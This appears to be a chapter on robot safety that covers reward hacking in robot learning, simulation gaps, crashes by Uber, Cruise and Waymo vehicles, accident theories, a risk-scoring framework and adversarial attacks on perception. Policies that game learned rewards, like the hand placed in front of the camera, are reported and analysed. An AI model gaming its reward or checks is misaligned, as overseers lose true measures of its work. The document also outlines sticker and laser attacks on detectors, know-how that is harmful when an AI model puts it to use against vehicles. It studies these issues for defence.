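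Policies that choose from a fixed list of actions face a milder problem. According to Simchowitz and colleagues, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that, with a suitable training loss, longer tasks may not make these policies perform any worse.

### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

Reinforcement learning can find solutions that nobody has demonstrated, but engineers have to turn their goal into a reward. If they reward the pallet vehicle whenever a sensor at the loading bay registers a pallet, it could earn more by moving one pallet back and forth past the sensor than by fetching new ones. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores well without doing what its designers intended.

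In a well-known example from 2017, researchers set out to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects without writing a formula for a good grasp. Instead, a person repeatedly compared two short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to success. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such surprises, reports that the policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that on video it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

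This result can be explained without assuming any intention to deceive. Early in training, the hand sometimes ended up in front of the object by chance. The judge saw only one viewpoint and preferred those clips, so training rewarded apparent grasps as much as real ones and made the movement more common.

People cannot judge every attempt, so researchers increasingly use a reward model, a network that scores videos of a robot's attempts. A policy can exploit a reward model too. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) explains that a policy may reach situations that were absent from the model's training data and that the model wrongly scores as successes.

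### A misleading reward on a physical robot

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, documented the problem on a physical arm. The task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They took a policy trained only by supervised learning and trained it further in simulation with different rewards. One reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model, and another from the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened. They then ran the resulting policies on a Franka Research 3 arm without further training.

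The table shows how often each policy succeeded or opened the wrong drawer, in per cent. Each row includes 120 trials on the arm.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Success, physical arm | Wrong drawer, simulated | Wrong drawer, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2 | 10.8 | 14.1 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| Simulator's record | 31.1 | 20.0 | 15.7 | 10.0 |
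| Robometer, corrected | 31.3 | 18.3 | 16.0 | 10.8 |

Training with Robometer raised the success rate but also nearly tripled the rate at which the arm opened the wrong drawer. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have thought the training was working. The Robometer policies made the arm open the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than policies trained on the simulator's record. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about 4 to 25 points, so it is fairly certain that the Robometer policies made this error more often, but not how much more often.

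Robometer had also passed an ordinary accuracy check. In simulated runs of the starting policy, it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. When the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure hid this weakness because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for reinforcement learning that penalises large departures from the starting policy. The new frequency of each outcome is proportional to

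old frequency × e^(score/β)

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting behaviour. On average, Robometer gave successes 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and other failures roughly 0.18. If β is 1 and every run gets the average score for its outcome, successes rise from 17% to 23% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 18%, while other failures fall from 69% to 58%. Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common even though it scores slightly less than success, because both mostly replace runs that score much lower.

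This suggests a test engineers can do before training. They run the starting policy, label the outcomes, and check whether the unwanted outcome scores higher on average than the runs it could replace. The test was correct in all nine simulated studies, including seven where the result was predicted in advance, but the studies covered only drawer opening and block stacking. For the corrected reward in the table, the researchers used the simulator to return every object not named in the instruction to its original place, then scored new images of the scene. This removed the reward for moving the wrong drawer, but it requires a simulator that can reset the objects.

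A flawed reward has also misled a policy that was learning on a physical arm. *Robometer* (2026) compares the reward model it introduces, also called Robometer, with another, RoboReward. The arm used a generalist policy steered by a smaller learned component. Training raised the success rate from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer. RoboReward often gave its top score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the error. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, and the comparison favours the paper's own model. Luo and colleagues later found that, in one set of simulated runs, Robometer's success test accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes.

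Other reward models make similarly basic mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where the toy was meant to go. The model gave 2 out of 5 to another robot, which had successfully opened a drawer.

Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment that used a physical circuit instead of a robot. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, rearranged the circuit to try to produce a steady 25-kilohertz signal. The winning circuit was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. It scored almost perfectly because the test measured each circuit's output for only two milliseconds, too briefly to show that the receiver's output was unstable.

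One practical defence is to have people check the cases where the reward is most likely to be exploited. Singh and colleagues periodically asked a person to check the image with the highest predicted probability of success, since false successes have to be among the high scores. With 25 to 75 such checks per training run, physical robots learned to place books on a shelf and drape cloth over objects in one to four hours. Wan and colleagues conclude from their survey that checks that need fewer resources and run more often are generally less trustworthy. A robot maker can use a learned reward for most of the training but still needs an independent measure of what the robot did.

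### The gap between simulation and reality

Luo and colleagues trained in simulation because training on a physical arm would be slower and bad actions could break things. Each training run took 5,040 attempts at the drawer, which would mean 84 hours of continuous work on a physical arm if each attempt and reset took one minute. But a simulator only approximates friction, contact, delays and camera images, so a policy can depend on details that are different on the real machine.

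In all four rows of the drawer table, the success rate was 36% to 42% lower on the arm than in simulation. For the starting policy alone, chance could almost explain the difference, since the arm succeeded in only 13 of 120 trials, but the pattern is the same in the other three rows. The Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer almost as often on the arm as in simulation (24.2% against 25.0%). Here the useful skill transferred less well than the unwanted behaviour, so engineers cannot assume that a flaw learned in simulation will fade on a real machine.

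The usual remedy is domain randomisation, varying the simulator's settings at random during training. Suppose the simulated pallet vehicle always brakes at 1 metre per second squared. From 1.5 metres per second it needs 1.13 metres to stop, so a policy might learn to start braking 1.2 metres from a rack. On a dusty floor where the vehicle brakes at only 0.8 metres per second squared, it would need 1.41 metres and would hit the rack at about 0.6 metres per second. If training varied the braking rate between 0.7 and 1.3, the policy would have to start braking about 1.6 metres away, or learn to adjust its braking to the floor based on how the vehicle responds.

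The engineers must choose what to vary and by how much. Too narrow a range may leave out the real floor, while too wide a range can make the vehicle needlessly slow. Randomisation also does not prepare the vehicle for conditions nobody thought to include, such as a loose cable on the floor. The drawer results do not show how much of the gap randomisation would have closed. To measure that, researchers would need to train policies with and without it and compare them on the same physical robot.

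A policy can also exploit errors in the simulator. Dharna and colleagues describe simulated hide-and-seek players that learned to ride on top of boxes, because the software let them move without touching the ground. Others pushed ramps through the walls. A physical robot could not use either trick, and varying the friction in the simulator might not have removed either error.

Learned simulators, in which a network predicts what will happen next, have the same weakness. In one experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, a policy trained inside a network's imitation of the video game Doom found movements that stopped the monsters from firing but did not work in the real game. Wan and colleagues warn that a robot can appear to succeed in a generated video of a task it would fail in reality, so a learned simulator can hide the errors that a test is meant to find.

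### Bursting in adaptive controllers

Engineers can also let a controller keep adjusting itself to the real machine while it works. Adaptive controllers did this decades before deep neural networks. Williams and Yampolskiy explain that these controllers could work normally for a long time, suddenly start to oscillate, and then become stable again. Engineers called this bursting, and it became a known problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when adaptive controllers were replacing simpler ones with fixed settings.

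A controller's estimates can drift during calm periods because it gets little informative data. Suppose it estimates how strongly a machine responds to a command, and the true value is 2 but the estimate has drifted to 5. The error it can observe is the difference between these values multiplied by the signal size x, or (5 − 2) × x. When the machine is almost still and x is 0.001, the error is 0.003, which sensor noise can easily hide. When x rises to 1, the error is 3, and the controller's commands are badly wrong. The machine starts to oscillate, but the large movements provide the data needed to correct the estimate, and the oscillation stops.

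This can happen even if the controller has been following its target accurately. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) distinguishes the performance error, which engineers can measure, from the learning error, which they cannot measure because they do not know the true parameter values. The performance error can fall to zero while the learning error remains large. The signals have to keep varying enough for the estimates to reach the true values, a condition called persistent excitation.

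The mechanism behind bursting is now well understood. Williams and Yampolskiy write that designers had no way to predict it because it appeared only when the controller was running the real machine, which may have been true of the first cases. *MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023) reproduces bursting in a small simulated example with a modern method for estimating a machine's state and unknown properties. The estimate drifts while the input is uninformative, then causes growing errors when the input changes. The paper limits this drift by continually pulling the estimate towards a fixed initial value, but this makes the estimate less accurate if the machine has changed.

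## Failures that arise between components

During bursting, the controller and the machine can both be working properly, and the failure comes from how they affect each other. Two pieces of software can fail in a similar way. Suppose the pallet vehicle's detector drops a person from its list after half a second without a sighting, to keep old detections off the map, and the planner speeds up whenever the list is empty. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they make the vehicle accelerate towards a worker who has stepped behind a pillar.

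The fault arises where the detector's output becomes the planner's input. The planner's engineers assumed that an empty list meant an empty aisle, but the detector's engineers had not designed it to mean that. Testing either component alone would not reveal the mistake.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, had one employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the radar had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 miles per hour. Gentle braking, at less than 2 metres per second squared, would have stopped the car in that distance. The driving system reported no sensor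 or system failure.

Software needs at least two positions of an object to predict where it is going. Uber's software stored these positions as a tracking history, but stopped using that history whenever the object's label changed. Each label also came with an assumption about movement. The software generally expected a vehicle to follow its lane, and treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. The table shows the results.

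| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
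| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, almost the width of two lanes on that road. The sensors recorded the woman's changing position throughout, but each time the software changed her label, it started predicting her path from scratch. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk.

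The failure therefore occurred in the handover between classification and path prediction. The labels were wrong, but the error might not have been fatal if the predictor had kept the pedestrian's earlier positions. Uber later changed the software to keep them. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the revised software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

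Another bad handover occurred between the software and the operator in the driver's seat. The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which Uber defined as a need for harder or more sudden braking than its set limits. It then held back the brakes for one second, giving itself time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms, but the software did not alert the operator until 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show.

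The delay probably did less harm than the limits on braking. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. If the software had braked immediately but stayed within Uber's limits, which also restricted how quickly braking could build up, the car would still have hit her at roughly 35 miles per hour instead of 39. Immediate braking at Uber's maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the speed to under 20 miles per hour. These estimates ignore the brakes' reaction time. But Uber had not designed the software to brake fully just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

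The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Switching off Volvo's system avoided these conflicts but left the operator as the main protection in an emergency.

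### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

Cruise explained in a recall report covering 950 vehicles that a collision-detection subsystem determined whether the car stayed where it was or pulled out of traffic after a crash, based on factors such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. In this case the subsystem classified the crash as a side impact and ordered the car to pull over.

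Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the crash from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent. The software tracked the pedestrian for 36 seconds, then lost her two seconds before the Cruise car hit her. After that it detected her only intermittently, and the car's own body then largely hid her from its lidar. The handover from tracking to collision detection was faulty because the collision detector depended on tracking data from just before the impact, and that data was poor.

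In Koopman's timeline, the car accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan until about a second after the Nissan hit her, but not when the collision detector needed the information. Exponent's conclusions can sound more favourable. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports the firm's finding that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both.

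Pulling over also depended on other components. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but a location error kept its software from registering this, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car stopped for only about a twentieth of a second before moving off. Staff at a remote assistance centre connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

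The car stopped early because one of its wheels was slipping against the pedestrian's body. It might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres. The software detected a problem with the car's motion and slowed it to a stop, but it did not detect that anyone was trapped, even though a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time.

Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman sees this as a reason to look beyond broken parts for "functional insufficiencies", where the system works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation. For example, almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not check for collisions between other road users.

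Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote staff to assess the scene before it moves. But a stopped car blocks traffic, and Cruise had already faced criticism for cars stranded in the road. Koopman suggests this criticism may have encouraged the decision to pull over automatically. He also cautions that the commissioned reports may present Cruise in the best possible light.

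Information also failed to pass between people. The remote contractors in Arizona had seen and heard the crash, but Cruise's incident team in San Francisco initially classed it as minor. The company's crisis team did not clearly establish that the car had dragged the pedestrian until 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash. Cruise then left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. California suspended the company's permits on 24 October.

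### Two Waymo recalls in 2026

In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles over a flood hazard that its software had detected. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that an unoccupied car came to a flooded section of a 40-mile-per-hour road on 20 April. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it away in San Antonio, Texas, according to The Washington Times (2026), but nobody was hurt.

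Waymo left the cause field on the form blank, so any account of the faulty handover is an inference. The fault most likely lies between detection and planning, because detection worked but the response was wrong. The planner may have slowed for water it was uncertain about, as it would for a pothole. Slowing down makes it safer to cross a pothole or a shallow puddle, but it does not stop deep moving water from carrying the car away.

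On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict when and where its cars could drive. These restrictions did not change how the software responds when a car reaches water. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

The freeway recall, which Waymo's safety board approved on 8 June, covered 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described six cases in April in which cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo said these cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction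 zone, or both.

A robot can cause harm by ranking hazards wrongly, even when it detects every one correctly. Suppose a planner gives a path 10 penalty points for passing close to a stopped truck and 3 for crossing a line of cones. It will steer through the cones to avoid the truck. This may be the best choice if the closed lane is empty, but not if people are working there, and the penalty for crossing the cones is the same in both cases. The fault then lies in the handover where the planner combines separate warnings into one ranking.

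Waymo did not report how many of the seven cars had this problem and how many failed to recognise the zone. Its software update addressed both causes and made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, which should help even when recognition is uncertain. All the affected cars had the update by 29 June. The seven incidents in one day also raise the question of how a single flaw affects many robots at once, which is a separate problem from the handover.

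### A collision on Ocado's warehouse grid

Warehouse robots can have similar failures, although there is less public evidence of them. At the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, robots run along a grid of rails above stacks of storage boxes and lift out boxes. In July 2021, robots collided on the grid and a fire followed.

Faults in different handovers could have caused the collision, and each would need a different remedy. A robot might have reported the wrong position to the software that assigns routes, the software might have sent two robots to the same square, or a correct command to stop might have arrived too late. The fire also shows why engineers have to consider physical connections as well as software. Robots that share a grid above densely packed stock can damage one another and the goods below, even if they exchange no data.

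### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in some systems because of how their parts are connected. As Williams and Yampolskiy summarise the theory, the danger arises when tight coupling is combined with complex interaction. Tight coupling means that a problem in one part quickly spreads to others, leaving people little time to step in. Complex interaction means that the parts affect one another in ways operators cannot follow as events unfold.

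Complexity and tight coupling are each less dangerous alone than together. Railways are tightly coupled, but their steps follow a fairly clear order. A mistake in one department of a university rarely spreads quickly to the rest, even though universities are complex. Chemical plants and nuclear power stations are both complex and tightly coupled. Most manufacturing is neither, since a few seconds usually separate one step on an assembly line from the next and an operator can see what has gone wrong.

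Perrow also argued that organisations cannot easily escape the problem. Giving local staff more freedom loosens the coupling between parts but makes the whole system more complex, and central control does the opposite. Extra safety equipment can also add complexity. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which further confused the operators. Uber faced a similar problem with two braking systems that could have issued conflicting commands.

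The Cruise crash fits the theory better than the Uber crash. Cruise's remote staff had no chance to understand the situation before the car moved off, and the error involved tracking, collision detection and location. In the Uber crash in Tempe, an attentive driver could have seen a person crossing the road and braked without knowing about tracking histories.

Calling a failure "inevitable" is also of little use without a time scale. Cruise estimated that its collision-detection flaw could contribute to a crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving 1 million miles a year would have one such crash every 10 to 100 years on average, which is perhaps longer than the software would stay in use. A fleet driving 100 million miles a year would have one to ten annually.

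### The high-reliability reply

Some organisations run dangerous, complex systems for long periods without major accidents. Researchers who study these high-reliability organisations, including Karl Weick and his colleagues, attribute their record to practices such as frequent training, redundancy, careful procedures and a culture in which staff look out for trouble. These organisations avoid Perrow's dilemma by letting people on the spot make decisions while everyone shares the same goals and concern for safety.

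Uber's test programme had few of these features. The NTSB found that Uber had no corporate safety plan and rarely checked recordings of its operators, although it could have. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, Fortune reported. Better supervision might have prevented the death despite the software's flaws.

A strong safety culture is not enough to find a bad handover between components. Someone at Uber still needed to ask what would happen to a pedestrian's tracking history when the system changed her label. Systematic hazard analysis is meant to help engineers ask such questions before a crash. A vigilant operator also needs time to act, which Cruise's remote staff did not have.

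### Gradual drift from procedure

Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009) reconciled the two theories by considering how organisations change over time. As Williams and Yampolskiy describe their work, an organisation starts with well-trained staff and strict procedures. People then become complacent because of its good record and take shortcuts that make daily work more efficient. Scott Snook, who studied such accidents, called the growing gap between written procedure and actual practice "practical drift".

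The shortcuts do little harm while the parts of the system can operate fairly independently. But in an emergency, everyone has to coordinate quickly and exactly as the designers intended, and people are no longer prepared to do so. High-reliability theory explains how organisations resist this drift, and normal accident theory explains what happens when a loosely coupled system suddenly has to become tightly coupled again.

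Uber's crash fits this pattern closely. Uber's procedures required operators to keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. But its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times. On the night of the crash, she looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. This had no serious consequence until she had to take over from the software within a fraction of a second.

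A kind of drift also occurred at Cruise. Koopman notes that the company had a written incident response plan, but staff did not follow it because it took too much manual work.

Almost any organisation departs from its procedures somewhere, so an investigator can nearly always find drift after an accident, which weakens drift as an explanation. Supporters of normal accident theory considered an earlier version of the idea useful only in hindsight. Drift also explains little about the software, since Uber's rule for discarding tracking histories did not depend on the operators' growing complacency.

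### Williams and Yampolskiy's framework

Williams and Yampolskiy turn these theories into a method for assessing an AI system before it fails. The analyst first lists the system's targets, which are the things its output can affect. For example, the analyst could treat the output of a chemical plant's controller as a signal, as the movement of a valve, or as a change in a chemical reaction. Each has different consequences, so the analyst repeats the relevant scoring for each target.

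Four properties indicate whether a person could intervene in time. Time delay is how long an output takes to have a significant effect. Observability, scored from 0 to 5, is how well people can see the system's internal state. Human attention is how much time operators spend monitoring the system when nothing seems wrong. Correctability, also scored from 0 to 5, is how easily operators can deal with a failure, for example by switching to a backup.

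To estimate the maximum damage, the analyst imagines that a malicious person has taken control of the AI component. The estimate depends heavily on which other safeguards the analyst expects to work. Losing the cooling controller at a nuclear plant might halt production for a day if the backup works, or harm millions of people if the backup and the containment both fail.

The risk of a system accident, from low to catastrophic, depends on the system's coupling and complexity. The analyst then considers the energy level, which is low for household appliances, medium for transport and high for nuclear power. The knowledge gap is how far the use of a technology exceeds people's understanding of it. The likely scale of damage depends on the energy level and the knowledge gap, as does the most distant group the damage could reach: operators, other staff and users, bystanders or future generations.

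Finally, the analyst rates the AI itself from 0 to 3 for autonomy, complexity of goals, potential to escape its intended limits and resemblance to a human. These scales are mainly useful for more general systems. Williams and Yampolskiy give a robot vacuum cleaner 0 on all four.

The scores lead to recommendations. A system that acts quickly and is hard to observe needs a monitor. If people can't easily correct a system and can't take it offline, it needs a backup without AI. If the system accident risk is medium or higher, engineers should simplify the connections around the AI and add central control. A target that could cause great damage needs conventional safeguards and human oversight. A system that poses significant risks to bystanders or future generations needs an ethics committee.

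### Scoring the Cruise pullover

The table scores one target, the Cruise car's movement after a collision, on the main properties. The scores are illustrative and are based only on what an analyst could have known before October 2023.

| Property | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time delay | Under a second | The software can move the car without waiting for approval |
| Observability | 2 out of 5 | Remote staff receive video and sound, but these do not explain the software's choice |
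| Human attention | Intermittent | Nobody supervises the car continuously |
| Correctability | 1 out of 5 | There is no driver to take over |
| Maximum damage | Several deaths | A malicious person could drive the car into a crowd |
| Coupling | High | Tracking affects collision detection, which directly affects movement |
| Complexity | Complex | People and vehicles can end up in unexpected positions |
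| System accident risk | Catastrophic | High coupling combined with complex interaction |
| Energy level | Medium | The framework's category for transport |
| Knowledge gap | Medium | The technology is in public use but still new |
| Likely damage | Medium, reaching bystanders | Medium energy combined with a medium knowledge gap |

The resulting recommendations include a monitor, a conventional safeguard and human oversight. A simple rule that kept the car still after any collision until a person had checked the cameras would provide all three. The rule would have prevented the dragging, and Koopman recommended something close to it after the crash. The analyst would only have had to notice that the car could move after a crash before anyone had checked around it, without imagining a pedestrian thrown from another car.

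However, that result depends on choosing the right function to score. An analyst who scored only "driving in traffic" would probably have reached the same general recommendations without considering what the car should do after a collision. Many other robotaxi functions would get similar scores, so the framework gives little guidance on which to examine first.

### What the framework can predict

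The framework is most useful for finding places where a failure would be hard to stop, but it does not predict which failure will occur or how often. Engineers could not have learned from the scores that Uber's software discarded tracking histories, or that Waymo's planner gave the wrong priority to construction zones. They would have had to trace the data from one component to the next to find those faults.

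Some of the scores are also sensitive to small differences in judgement. If an analyst raised the knowledge gap in the Cruise table from medium to high, the likely damage would change from medium harm reaching bystanders to high harm reaching future generations, which seems implausible for one car pulling over.

Other scores depend on facts that people may not know before an accident. Uber's written procedures required the operator to watch the road continuously, which would have justified a high score for human attention, but the recordings showed that the operator did not do so. Williams and Yampolskiy warn that people pay less attention as automation increases, but they give no method for estimating how much less.

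Williams and Yampolskiy's own examples also show how difficult prediction is. They put the maximum damage from a robot vacuum cleaner's movement at about $200, but a footnote describes one that became tangled in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. Paramedics had to free her, and they acknowledge that this was more harm than they had thought possible. The news report they cite was published in 2015, six years before their paper, so a search of past incidents could have corrected the estimate.

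They also scored HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, twice with the same framework. They gave it 2 for its potential to escape its limits when they used what the film reveals, but 0 when they used only what the crew knew beforehand, so knowing the outcome changed the score.

Williams and Yampolskiy acknowledge that applying the framework to real systems would show where it does and does not help. One good test would be to have several people independently score many robots before deployment, then compare the scores with later accidents. That would show whether different analysts reach similar scores and whether robots with worse scores cause more harm.

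## Deliberate attacks on sensors, models and networks

To estimate the maximum damage a system could do, Williams and Yampolskiy imagine that a malicious person controls its AI component. A real attacker can try to influence that component in three ways. The attacker can change the scene in front of a sensor, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign. The attacker can also interfere with the sensor's signal, such as by sending laser pulses that a scanner registers as reflections of its own. Finally, the attacker can break into the robot's software or the network that connects it to other machines.

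A software flaw can expose every robot that runs the same version, whereas a sticker affects only the robots that pass it, and an attacker has to keep a laser aimed at its target.

### Why small changes can fool a network

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can use much the same calculation to adjust an image's pixels so that the loss increases. Researchers call the resulting image an adversarial example.

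Suppose the pallet vehicle's detector gives "person" a raw score 3 points higher than "not a person", which softmax converts to a confidence of 0.95. The image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and changing one pixel by 0.02 moves the difference in scores by 0.0004. If the attacker changes every pixel by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the difference, it falls by 10,000 × 0.0004, or 4 points, from 3 to −1. The confidence drops to 0.27, although few people would notice the change in the image. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the difference by about 0.04.

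A real network often behaves roughly like a simple sum when the changes are small. The example also shows why testing with random noise gives little protection against an attacker. Williams and Yampolskiy cite an experiment on a learned policy in which deliberately chosen disturbances exposed failures that random ones would have been extremely unlikely to reveal.

This arithmetic does not explain why a well-trained network responds to such faint patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that it does so because the patterns predict the correct label well. They call these patterns, which people do not perceive, non-robust features because a small change can disrupt them. For example, a person recognises a dog by its ears and muzzle, but a network may also use a faint texture that is more common in photographs of dogs.

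*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts an experiment in which researchers altered images slightly to push a network towards a wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. To a person, many of the labels would look like mistakes, such as a dog labelled "cat". Yet the new network classified ordinary photographs well, so the faint patterns added to the images must have carried real information. An image designed to fool one network often fools another, perhaps partly because both have learned the same patterns. An attacker therefore does not always need a copy of the robot's software.

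Unlike the orange vest, which stops being predictive as soon as the detector moves to a warehouse with different clothing, a non-robust feature can remain predictive on new photographs. Even a fresh test set may therefore not reveal that the network depends on such a feature.

Engineers can reduce that dependence by training the network on correctly labelled adversarial examples. But the network then loses some useful information and becomes less accurate on ordinary images. In a warehouse that never faced an attacker, this protection could cause robots to overlook more workers and bring no benefit.

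The theory does not cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some do not use non-robust features and appear to be blind spots in a particular set of weights. Removing non-robust features would not necessarily eliminate these examples.

### Stickers on stop signs

A sticker meant to hide a road sign from a car's driving software has to keep working as the car approaches and the sign grows larger in the image. The software combines many images, so hiding the sign in only a few of them is not enough.

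For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed altered stop signs from a real road and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. They then used those detection rates in a simulated driving system. The best attack had a 71% success rate against its detector, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

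The 71% figure overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over nine distance ranges up to 45 metres, and the detector could not find even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged the same way, the miss rate for the unaltered sign was 66%, so the sticker added only about five percentage points. The car needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour, and another detector still found the altered sign in 90% of images taken just before the car came that close to it.

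Attackers can also design for the whole vehicle. SysAdv, a new attack that takes braking distance and the rest of the driving system into account, raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70 percentage points. Defences have also improved. *AdROD* (2026) tested two hardened detectors against a SysAdv patch, and neither led to a missed stop at speeds up to 35 kilometres per hour, though one had a rare missed stop at 40.

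The best evidence on commercial cars comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tested four car models from best-selling US brands on the roof of a parking structure, at 5 miles per hour in sunny weather. Because they had no access to the cars' software, they designed the attacks on two publicly available detectors, using three published methods for hiding signs. They ran each of the six resulting attacks three times for each combination of car and sign.

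| Car and sign | Did the car remember a sign after it disappeared? | Attacks that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 attacks worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 52% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

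The researchers suggest that memory is a major reason for the difference. Three of the cars kept a sign in memory until they had driven past its position, even if they had detected it for only one second a minute earlier. A sticker therefore has to hide the sign whenever the car might detect it. If it succeeds 90% of the time at each of 20 independent moments, it has a 12% chance of hiding the sign throughout. Memory helps an attacker who uses a fake sign, because the car has to detect it only once.

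However, memory does not explain the differences between the cars. Car 1 had no such memory but resisted all six attacks, while the only car that was fooled did have it. The cars' detectors may have been too different from the public ones. The test also measured what the cars displayed to the driver, not whether they braked. An attacker with a copy of a car's software might do much better.

The outcome of a successful attack depends partly on whether the backup system uses the same data as the system under attack. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) simulated successful patch attacks on OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program for ordinary cars. The study changed the network's outputs directly, so it did not measure how often a real patch would work. OpenPilot was highly vulnerable, and the results supported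 using independent sensors for emergency braking. Attacks on steering were harder to counter, though very alert drivers prevented more of the resulting accidents.

### False signals

A lidar scanner relies on the timing of its own returning pulses, so an attacker with another laser can add false returns or drown out real ones. Early attempts often failed against complete perception software. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) replayed laboratory attacks against Baidu's Apollo driving software, but they produced no fake obstacles. The false points were far fewer than those from a real car and covered a much narrower angle.

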